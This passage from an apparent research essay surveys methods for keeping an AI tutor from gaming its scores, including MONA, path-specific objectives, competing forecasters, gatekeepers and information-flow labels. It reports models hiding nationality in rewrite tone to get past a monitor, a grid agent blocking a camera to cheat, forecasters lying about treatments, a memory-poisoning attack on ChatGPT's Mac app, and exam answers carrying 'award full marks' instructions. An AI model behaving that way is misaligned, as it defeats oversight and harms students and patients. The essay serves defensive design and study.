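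The second experiment used invented loan applications in which nationality always matched the correct decision and cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't change how well the model decided.

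The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its result served as the approval. The model again learned to pass on nationality through its tone. A school would make the same mistake if it approved a tutor's lessons based on the marks the tutor gave a simulated student.

MONA doesn't stop a bad action that is rewarded within one step, such as telling a teacher what she wants to hear. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate a chatbot's advice, so the chatbot gains less by misleading them about what will happen. The two remedies conflict, because showing raters outcomes makes their ratings depend on those outcomes, the same dependence that undid MONA's protection.

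Good approval may also be hard to supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a simple grid game in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original study's data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After training with MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned model of it, the agent in the best run never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original work, so longer training might close much of the gap.

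### Ignoring one path through the person

An AI tutor should change what a student knows but shouldn't gain by changing what she wants. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose path-specific objectives, which allow developers to reward the first effect and ignore the second. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it deliberately. Political beliefs and a student's ambitions are examples. Developers then calculate the training reward as if the delicate part had followed its natural course, whatever the system did to it.

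Suppose a tutor earns reward when a student reaches her own goal, which is initially a top grade. She has a 40% chance of getting one without help. Good teaching would raise that chance to 60%, but persuading her to settle for a pass would give her a 90% chance of reaching the lower goal. Under an ordinary reward, persuasion earns more. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if her goal were still a top grade, so teaching earns 0.6 and persuasion earns 0.4.

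To do this, developers need to estimate how her goal would have developed otherwise. They can simulate a different, trusted tutor, assume a rule for how goals usually change, or hold the goal at its present value. When effects unfold over many steps, as they do in a year of teaching, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, and developers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

The researchers tried all three options in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift continued, because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing an incentive makes people safe only if they can withstand unintended influence, such as the discouragement a truthful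 forecast of failure can cause a student.

### Indifference to change and resistance to it

Training a system to have no reason to change people is different from training it to keep them as they are. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the first with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary agent pushes her into the river. With a path-specific objective that treats her as still on the path, the agent takes the long path. If she falls in by accident, it takes the short one. This agent has no incentive to influence where she stands, whereas an agent rewarded for keeping her in place would have a reason to stop her from walking away.

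Penalizing change risks creating that second kind of agent. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past clicks to predict how a new recommender would alter users' preferences. They then rewarded the recommender for showing items that users would like under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their original ones, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. This penalizes moving people away from the last two sets, but it doesn't cut any causal arrow.

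In simulation, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the sum of the three measures from 6.33 to 16.05. Because the recommender was trained to increase that sum, the rise shows that the training worked but doesn't establish that users were better off. The method also requires an assumption about how users choose items. A learned user model, used both to train and to evaluate the recommenders, correctly ranked the penalised one first but estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A developer who relied on such a model could badly underestimate the harm an unpenalised system does.

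The same researchers warn against a system that actively keeps preferences static. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how one can arise. In its example, an assistant decides whether to show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes now but would enjoy once they had converted him. Rewarding his satisfaction at each moment favours converting him. Rewarding only what he wanted at the start avoids this, unless he was already a believer. In that case, the assistant's best strategy is to keep him believing and to win him back if he loses interest. A tutor whose fixed target was the goals a discouraged student held in October would have the same reason to keep her from aiming higher.

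Indifference is usually the better aim for a scorer. It leaves students free to change and teachers free to help them, while a penalty for change would lower the scorer's reward when a student comes to love statistics. The adviser shouldn't be completely indifferent, because it needs a reason to increase the student's knowledge, but it can be indifferent to her goals.

Indifference has limits too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including one that scores results by how preferences would have developed naturally, and found that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust later.

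### Making forecasters compete

Proper scoring rules reward honesty when the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. One way to restore it is to ask for conditional forecasts, which state what would happen after each possible decision. But the forecaster can then lie about one option to make people choose another.

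Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit treating patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The forecaster is scored only on its forecast for the option the doctors choose. If it reports both figures honestly, the doctors give the care, and the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that 95% would die with the care, the doctors withhold it, and the error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The lie gets a better score because patients' outcomes are easier to predict without the care.

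Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one for its accuracy minus its rivals' accuracy. If the true chance is q and two forecasters say p and r, the first one's reward under squared error is

(r − q)² − (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which made predictable outcomes attractive, appears in both forecasters' losses and cancels out. If both are honest, each earns zero whatever the doctors choose. If one claims 95% and the other truthfully says 20%, the doctors act on the more favourable forecast and give the care. The liar then loses 0.56, and the honest forecaster gains the same amount. Hudson proved that if all the forecasters know the true chances, the decision-maker gets the best option in every equilibrium. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can achieve that result.

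Hudson also trained networks in a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A network trained alone became more accurate about the actions it steered people towards and less accurate overall. Networks trained to compete improved on both measures and led to better decisions. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. One version, in which the competing forecasts differed slightly, removed it faster than training that stopped rewarding the manipulation. Both forecasts can come from one model, so a school wouldn't need to buy two.

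In the tutor example, this method would suit a school deciding which students get extra lessons. It wouldn't suit a forecast that students hear, because their reaction isn't a decision the school can list in advance. The formula requires q to be the same for both forecasters. If a student's effort depends on which forecast she believes, a forecaster can still win by moving q towards its own number. The theorem also assumes that the forecasters share the same information, and competition can't expose a mistake they all make.

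### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it does to the diagram | Data needed | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Cuts forecast → student in the cases that count | Independent results for a random holdout | Nobody else gives the holdout a forecast | Errors about people who hear the forecast |
| Decoupled approval | Cuts action → its own rating | Ratings of actions not taken | Tampering shifts all ratings equally | Actions that raise their own ratings |
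| MONA | Cuts later results → present choice | Judgements of each step's likely value | Approval doesn't depend on outcomes | Flattery that works in one step |
| Path-specific objective | Cuts tutor → student's goals when calculating reward | A causal model of how goals develop | People are safe from unintended influence | Drift continues as a side effect |
| Preference-change penalty | Adds a cost for change | Past behaviour and a model of choice | The baseline changes are acceptable | Discourages good changes too |
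| Joint scoring | Cancels the reward for predictable results | Rival forecasts for each decision | Forecasters share information, and the listed decisions cover all influence | Reactions to hearing the forecast |

A school's developers would do best to start with a holdout for the tutor's forecast, because it needs no model of students' psychology and its main assumption is easy to check. They could train the lessons on approval that teachers give before anyone knows the results, and use joint scoring if the school uses the forecasts to choose extra help. Path-specific objectives and penalties depend on knowing how a student would have developed otherwise, so they are more useful for comparing tutors in simulation than for training one that a school will rely on.

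None of these experiments involved real students, and none of the methods makes it safe for the tutor to award the final grade, because the holdout results would then be marks that the tutor itself gave.

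## Keeping scorer and adviser apart in an agent system

Training methods can stop a tutor from gaining by influencing students, but they don't stop it from reading a student's lesson history just before it marks her exam. To prevent that, developers have to control what each part of the system can see and do. They can build the tutor as a small system of agents with a firewall inside it. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. The final grade calls for a scorer from another organisation, so an exam board would run the scorer's half of the system, but developers would still need to control the same flows of information.

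### The parts and the flows between them

A developer could build the tutor in five steps:

1. Create the adviser, an agent that teaches, sets exercises, gives hints and forecasts each student's grade. It has its own memory.
2. Create the scorer, an agent that reads one exam answer at a time and returns a mark with reasons. It keeps no memory of earlier answers and can't send messages.
3. Create a store for student work, with practice work and exam answers in separate sections. Students submit exam answers straight to the store, so the adviser can't edit them.
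4. Create a store for scores.
5. Put a gatekeeper between all of these. The gatekeeper is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It compares each request to read or send something with a fixed list of rules, and records what it decides.

Security engineers call a program like the gatekeeper a reference monitor. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, every request must pass through the monitor, and the components it controls must be unable to alter it. Each component should also have only the permissions its task requires.

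| Flow | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Practice work and tutoring transcripts to adviser | Allow | The adviser can't teach without them |
| Exam answer to scorer | Allow, without the student's name | The scorer has to judge it |
| Practice work to scorer | Forbid | Old mistakes shouldn't count against a student who has since learned |
| Tutoring transcripts to scorer | Summarise as a few fixed facts | Exam rules may limit help, but other details could sway the mark |
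| Adviser's forecast to scorer | Forbid | The scorer might mark towards it |
| Exam questions and answers to adviser | Delay until grades are final | The adviser could teach the answers |
| Marking rules to adviser | Allow what the exam board publishes, forbid the rest | Private details make gaming easier |
| Scores to adviser | Delay until grades are final, then summarise by topic | Fast, detailed scores reveal the marking rules |
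| Scores to the adviser's training | Forbid | Training would reward whatever pleases the scorer |
| Scores to the scorer's training | Allow once human examiners have checked them | The scorer would otherwise learn its own mistakes |
| Adviser's changes to exam answers or scores | Forbid | The adviser could raise grades without teaching |

Of these rules, teachers are most likely to resent the delay on scores, but quick scores would let an adviser test the real marker thousands of times overnight. The adviser should therefore mark practice work itself, using the published mark scheme. Its marks may sometimes be wrong, but they are used only to guide teaching.

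No program can control what the student carries between the adviser and the scorer. She will take what she has learned into the exam, which is the purpose of teaching. She may also show the adviser her marked paper afterwards, which would reveal a little about how the scorer works. Setting new questions each year makes that information less useful.

### Why code has to enforce the rules

A language model processes everything in its context together, so telling it to ignore a lesson transcript when it marks doesn't remove the transcript's influence. This is a reason to use separate agents for teaching and marking, even though a single agent would be cheaper.

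Models also follow rules of this kind unreliably. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested three language models on computer commands. Each was told to require approval before anything dangerous, then judged 150 requests five times each. The models let through 78% of openly dangerous operations and 95% of disguised ones. These figures overstate how often the models went ahead without asking, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. But repeated answers to the same request agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, and a school couldn't rely on a firewall that worked only some of the time.

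Jing then put a fixed program between the agent and the computer. Disguised attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time without it and 30.8% with it. Adding a sandbox, which limits the files an agent can access regardless of what it requests, lowered their success rate to 7.7%. The full system also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. For the tutor, the sandbox result is a reason to keep lesson histories off any disk the scorer can reach, rather than rely on the gatekeeper to recognise every improper request.

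### Separate memories and separate duties

Two agents aren't separate if they share a memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) warns that information leaks between sessions by default unless stored items carry labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

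In an AI tutor, shared memory could bias scores even without an attacker. If the adviser saved the note "she is stronger than her answers suggest" about a student, the scorer might later read it and raise her exam mark. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly shares an item. The scorer needs no lasting memory, because it can start each exam answer with an empty one.

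Some actions are too sensitive for one party to complete alone. Accountants separate duties for such actions, so that, for example, one employee requests a payment and another approves it. Adding agents to a system doesn't by itself separate duties. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a method for measuring who can do what in an agent system, counts how many parties must act together, and that number rises only when duties are actually separated. Changing the tutor's marking rules should take two parties, such as a developer who proposes the change and an exam board that approves it.

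*L3M* (2026) builds such limits into the software that runs agents. An agent can give permissions to agents it creates but never to itself, and in one suggested arrangement, the agent that builds a program can't run it. If the tutor's adviser creates a helper agent to finish a task, the helper shouldn't be able to read exam answers that the adviser can't.

Each approval must also apply to one exact file. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get approval for one file, replace it with another and run the replacement. Rechecking the file's contents just before use raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61% to 90%. An exam board should likewise approve a specific version of the marking rules, and the gatekeeper should refuse any other.

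Jing also repeats a warning from an industry analysis that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. The adviser and scorer therefore shouldn't be able to approve each other's requests for information. Either the gatekeeper, applying fixed rules, or a person should decide.

### Limiting what an agent may read next

Fixed permissions work when each agent has a permanent job. A company may instead run a pool of identical agents and give each one whatever task comes next. Brewer and Nash published a rule in 1989 that suits this arrangement, based on the barriers that stop a consultant from using one client's secrets to advise a competitor. The consultant can begin with any client, but what she reads limits what she may read afterwards.

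Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, restate the rule precisely and prove its properties with the help of computer checks. Each file belongs to a dataset, such as one company's records, and each dataset belongs to a conflict class, such as banks. Someone may read file o only if every file o′ that they have already read meets the condition

dataset(o′) = dataset(o) or class(o′) ≠ class(o)

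A consultant who has read Bank A's files can keep reading them and can open an oil company's files, but she can't open Bank B's. But she may write to a file only if everything she has read comes from that file's dataset. Once she opens the oil company's files, she can't write to Bank A's, because she could leave the oil company's secrets there for others to find.

In the tutor, each student's exam can be a conflict class with two datasets: her lesson history, and her exam answer with a copy of the marking rules. A new agent may open either, but once it has read her lesson history, the gatekeeper blocks it from reading her exam answer. Under the writing rule, an agent that has read two students' histories can no longer write to either student's file, so the company should start a new agent for each student.

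Capozucca and colleagues also report an early objection to conflict classes. A student's maths adviser and physics adviser could reasonably share notes, although neither should share them with the scorer. Putting all three in one conflict class would also stop the two advisers from sharing notes with each other. Later versions of the rule avoid this by listing the pairs that conflict.

A developer can shut down an agent that has read a client's files and start another without its memory, whereas a human consultant can't forget the files. The gatekeeper can treat the replacement as a new reader only if nobody has trained its model on those files.

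### Labels that follow the data

The Brewer-Nash rule controls access to files, but the adviser might copy a detail from a transcript into a note, and later from the note into a report. Information-flow control deals with this by labeling each piece of data and passing the label on to anything made from it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft. Each FIDES label lists who may read the data and records whether the data are trusted. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Any mixture that includes untrusted data is itself untrusted. FIDES checks the labels before each action. It won't send data to anyone not on the list, and it blocks important actions that untrusted data could have influenced.

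Labels spread quickly because nobody can reliably tell which of a model's inputs affected its answer. If an adviser reads one confidential score at the start of a lesson, everything it writes afterwards carries the same restriction. In a simple system, the agent would soon be unable to do anything useful.

FIDES slows this spread by hiding restricted text from the agent that plans the work. The agent sees only a name for the text and can pass that name to another program without reading the text itself. If the plan depends on the contents, a second model that cannot act reads them. FIDES can force that model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains that CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

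A tutor also has to remember students from one lesson to the next, so labels must last as long as its memory does. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, and *Flowsh* (2026) does the same for files, so the restriction carries over into new sessions. In SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, a summary keeps the restrictions of whatever it summarises. Under *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can't remove a label by explaining why the data are harmless, because only a release rule that people have written in advance can remove it.

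### One label from a lesson to the exam

Suppose a student asks the adviser for help with a statistics assignment in March. The label on that conversation would affect the system in the following ways:

1. The gatekeeper labels the conversation as readable only by the student and the adviser. It also labels it untrusted, because the student can type anything.
2. The adviser saves a note that she confuses a sample with a population. The note receives the same label as the conversation.
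3. A week later, the adviser combines the note with the published syllabus to plan a lesson. Anyone may read the syllabus, but only the student and the adviser may read the plan.
4. In June, the adviser tries to send the note to the scorer as useful background. The scorer isn't on the list of readers, so the gatekeeper blocks the message and records the attempt.
5. The exam rules require the assignment to be the student's own work, so the scorer needs to know whether she had hints. A release rule covers this one question. The gatekeeper checks the log of hints and gives the scorer a yes or a no.
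6. The scorer's mark goes into the score store, with a label that keeps it from the adviser until grades are final.

If the system had no log of hints, a model could read the conversation and answer the question with yes or no. This would limit how much information passes, but the answer could still be wrong, for example if the student had typed a false claim that she worked alone. Costa and colleagues accept a similar weakness in FIDES, where an email could trick the reading model into producing an empty summary.

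The limit also applies to each answer separately. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible sets of answers, enough to describe a student in detail. The release rules should therefore list the permitted questions instead of letting the scorer invent its own.

The exam answer is also untrusted, and the scorer has to read it. A student could include an instruction to award full marks, perhaps because the adviser had found that this worked. The gatekeeper can reject anything from the scorer except a mark in the permitted range and the reasons for it. This prevents the instruction from causing harm elsewhere, but the instruction can still raise the mark.

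Another gap in FIDES is that it blocks direct copying but not everything someone could infer from an agent's behaviour. If the adviser could see the exam questions in May, labels could stop it from quoting them, but it could still set extra exercises on the topics they cover. SPA covers some of these cases by also restricting actions that depend on hidden data. It is simpler to keep the questions from the adviser until the exam is over.

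### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues, and Girrens and Wang, used AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and messages, to measure how much useful work these checks prevent. Girrens and Wang also split the tasks into linked requests, so that an agent had to reuse earlier results. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack. The figures for the first two designs are averages that weight the four kinds of task equally.

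| Design | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels (GPT-4o) | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES (GPT-4o) | 61% | 50% |
| SPA, single requests (GPT-5.4-nano) | 53% | 29% |
| SPA, linked requests (GPT-5.4-nano) | 63% | 35% |

Hiding restricted data lowered FIDES's success when no checks applied, but with the checks on, FIDES succeeded more often than the ordinary agent. Neither design allowed an attack that broke its rules when the checks were on. With the more capable model o1, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

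SPA's results support strict labels less strongly. SPA fixes its plan before it reads any outside data, and this alone limited successful attacks to 4 in 949 for single requests. The label checks stopped those four but also prevented almost half of the tasks that SPA would otherwise have completed. Girrens and Wang point out that the attack they used hardly tests the danger of harmful data stored in memory, so labels may help more than this comparison suggests.

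Better programming tools may help agents complete more tasks while still following a policy. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have agents write their actions as short programs. A type checker tests each program before it runs and rejects any that would break the policy. Any agent that such a program starts is under the same limits or stricter ones. Zhou et al. report that agents completed more AgentDojo tasks this way than with CaMeL.

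Most of SPA's losses came from tasks in which an agent had to act on outside data, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. A scorer only reads an answer and returns a mark, so strict checks should hinder it little, but they could hinder the adviser more. AgentKernel labels each memory separately instead of giving a whole session the strictest label of anything in it. With labels like these, one confidential score wouldn't have to restrict a whole lesson.

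Even a perfectly efficient firewall keeps exam results from the adviser, possibly until it is too late to help the student. A school can supplement the adviser's own diagnostic tests by setting a mock exam with different questions and giving the adviser the results immediately.

### Two agents built on one model

Labels control what passes between agents, but agents built on the same model start with the same tendencies and make many of the same mistakes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the source of each answer hidden.

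A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank that the seven other models gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a marking guide, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

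A student's exam answer isn't the model's own text, so these figures don't apply directly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied a somewhat closer case, in which models judged text from other models in the same family but never their own. Each of the four families received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. Controlling for quality didn't remove the difference.

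Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. On average, the judges gave each word or part of a word in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. A student who reads one model's explanations all year may start to write like that model, and a scorer from the same family might then favour her answers. None of these studies tested that, so the size of any advantage is unknown. The preference isn't universal. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from two families slightly favoured their own, but a third judged its own family more harshly than the others did.

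Mistakes shared by the scorer and the adviser threaten accurate marking more directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that model judges accept wrong answers when they make the same error, and that they inflate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. A scorer that shares an adviser's misunderstanding of p-values could therefore accept it as correct.

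Buying the scorer from another company helps, but doesn't make its errors independent of the adviser's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of judge from different vendors. A school should choose a scorer from another model family and still compare some of its marks with those of human examiners.

### When no agent checks the whole system

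Dividing work among agents can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

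The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

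Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams did. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The behaviours explained the difference less well for the news recommender. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

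Neither having agents review one another's work nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it.

A firewall could make this problem worse, because it gives each agent a narrow job and hides the rest of the process from it. The scorer might mark 40 exam answers that contain the same memorised paragraph without flagging the repetition, because that isn't part of its job, while the adviser that taught the paragraph has no access to the exam. Someone should be responsible for noticing patterns like this that involve both agents.

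Copying the remedy exactly would break the firewall, because an agent that can change everything could pass information between the two sides or alter the marks. A safer choice is a person or agent outside both teams who can read both sides and stop the release of grades, but can't teach, mark or edit a score. The Brewer-Nash rule normally forbids anyone from reading both sides, so this person or agent needs an explicit exception.

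### One owner for both sides

A gatekeeper enforces whatever rules its owner gives it. If one company owns the scorer, the adviser and the gatekeeper, a manager can relabel the tutoring transcripts or let the adviser see scores earlier. Girrens and Wang state that SPA also depends on the people who deploy it to write sound policies.

An exam board can make such changes harder by approving each version of the gatekeeper's rules and keeping its own copy of the log. It shouldn't assume that an ordinary log will reveal tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records that would reveal it.

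The company would still set both agents' objectives, and it could choose the version of the scorer that passed the most students. The labels wouldn't prevent this, because the choice needs no forbidden information. This is another reason for the exam board to choose the scorer.

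## Checking that scores stay valid and the separation holds

An exam board that has separated its scorer from its adviser still has to check every year that the scores are right and that the two remain separate. The obvious way to check a forecast is to compare it with what happened later, but this works only if nobody acts on the forecast first.

### When agreement stops being evidence

A prediction can become one of the causes of the outcome that evaluators use to judge it, which *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* calls "post-deployment criterion endogeneity". Suppose a chatbot tells a man for weeks that he is anxious, and he then describes himself as anxious on a questionnaire. He may have been anxious all along, the chatbot may have made him anxious, or he may have just picked up its vocabulary. Evaluators can't find out which by giving him a new questionnaire,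 because he would still be answering after weeks of hearing the chatbot's interpretation.

In medicine the outcome is often less open to interpretation, but the problem remains. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre turns away the patients who would have gained most.

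In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.60 when everyone gets treatment and 0.71 under the new policy. It rises because a fifth of the patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have survived six months with radiotherapy, now die without it.

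When acting on a score does good, the score's AUC can fall instead of rise. If a school used to help nobody and now helps the students at highest risk of dropping out, the results of van Amsterdam and colleagues imply that a fall in AUC means the help worked and a rise means it did harm. They prove this only for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and an unchanged mix of people, and they recommend the rule only for looking back at models deployed without a proper trial.

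Calibration is no safer as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the same simple setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients. If acting on the forecasts had changed patients' chances, the forecasts would no longer match the outcomes. A school therefore has reason to worry if its dropout forecasts stay just as accurate after it starts paying for help. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues read American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring AI as concentrating on predictive performance.

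### A holdout of 200 students

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 students a 40% risk of dropping out. The school chooses 200 of them at random as a holdout and gives the other 800 extra help. Of the 800 who get help, 200 (25%) drop out, compared with 82 (41%) of the holdout.

The holdout shows what happens to such students without the help, and 41% is close to the forecast, so the score was right. The help cut dropout by 16 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

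√(0.41 × 0.59/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/800) ≈ 0.038

which gives a 95% interval from about 9 to 23 points. If the school had helped all 1,000 students, it would have seen only a forecast of 40% and a dropout rate of about 25%, and the model would have looked badly calibrated.

The table also includes a harmful case. The students' real risk is 25%, but the school responds to the score by moving them to an easier class, and more of them give up.

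| Case | Forecast | Dropout among the 800 | Dropout in the holdout | Conclusion without the holdout | Conclusion with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good score, useful help | 40% | 25% | 41% | The score is wrong | The score is right and the help works |
| Bad score, harmful response | 40% | 40% | 25% | The score is right | The score is too high and the response does harm |

A holdout of 200 students gives only a rough check on the score. Its dropout rate of 41% is close to the predicted 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 48%, so a true risk of 35% would also fit. If a model gives many different scores, the holdout needs students at each level of risk.

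The school also has to hide the holdout's scores from teachers, who might otherwise help those students or expect less of them. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a woman who went to school in Wisconsin, where the state scored children's risk of dropping out. She said that by listing children as high risk, "you're not even giving them a chance". To measure the effect of the label alone, a school would need a third random group whose teachers see the score but give no extra help.

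### Whether a school may withhold help

If the help cuts dropout by 16 points, about 32 students in the holdout left school who would have stayed with help. A smaller holdout does less harm but gives a less precise estimate of the effect. With 50 students in the holdout and 950 getting help, the expected number of extra dropouts is 8, and the interval for the effect widens to roughly 2 to 30 points.

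Withholding help from some students is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether the help works, since some kinds, such as taking students out of ordinary lessons, could do harm. It is also easier to defend when help is scarce. If the school has only 800 places, 200 students must go without, and a lottery is at least as fair as helping whoever asks first. Once a good trial has shown a large benefit and there are places for everyone, the school should end the holdout or make it much smaller. It should never withhold a response to immediate danger, such as a student's plan for suicide.

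Random delay is a milder option. Every student gets help, but a lottery decides whether it starts in September or January, and the school compares the two groups' attendance and marks in December. This measures only what changes during the wait, so it can miss an effect on dropping out, which may happen years later, when both groups have had the help. The essay on mental-state AI suggests a similar comparison for disclosure, between people who can delay or reject a system's interpretation and people for whom it takes effect at once. The difference in their later behaviour can show how much of the apparent agreement the system caused.

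A school can also score students without telling anyone. For a year, it computes the scores, seals them and keeps helping students by its old methods, so nobody loses help they would have had. It can then test the scores fairly against the results. This test measures how well the scores predict outcomes under the old methods, but not what would happen if teachers acted on them. Keeping the scores sealed is hard to justify if they might identify students in serious trouble whom teachers have missed.

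Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best experiment randomly chooses which caregivers get the model, then compares outcomes for all patients in both groups. For a tutor, this would mean randomly choosing whole schools, which also keeps the groups apart. But students at the same school tend to have similar results. With 50 students at each of 20 schools and a correlation of 0.05 between schoolmates' results, 1,000 students provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Comparing results before and after the model arrives is cheaper, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

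### What records alone can show

Many organisations never ran a trial and have only their records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when records are enough to reveal what a score did. They want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome Y for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ. To estimate it, they train a second model that takes both the features and the recorded prediction as inputs.

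A prediction's own effect on the outcome is hard to measure because the prediction usually depends only on the features. Suppose a student's final mark rises by 0.6 for each extra mark on an earlier test, and by another 0.2 for each extra mark the tutor forecasts, because a good forecast encourages her. If the tutor always forecasts exactly her earlier mark, we can learn from the records only that her final mark rises by 0.8 for each extra mark on the earlier test. Effects of 0.8 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.5, would fit those records equally well. But if a new version of the tutor raised every forecast by ten marks, final marks would stay the same under the first pair of effects and rise by five under the second.

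Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that records can separate the two effects in three situations:

- The predictions contain some randomness, for instance because the developers added noise to protect privacy. Students with the same earlier mark then hear different forecasts.
- The predictive model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcome. If earlier marks affect final marks in a straight line but the forecasts follow a curve, any matching curve in the final marks must come from the forecasts.
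- The predictions fall into classes, such as pass and fail. Students just either side of a boundary are nearly alike but get different predictions.

Randomness is the most reliable of the three methods because it requires the fewest assumptions, but a regulator is unlikely to let a bank set interest rates partly at random. The other two methods also assume that the features and the prediction have separate effects that add together. Without that assumption, we can use a boundary between classes to estimate the effect only on people close to it.

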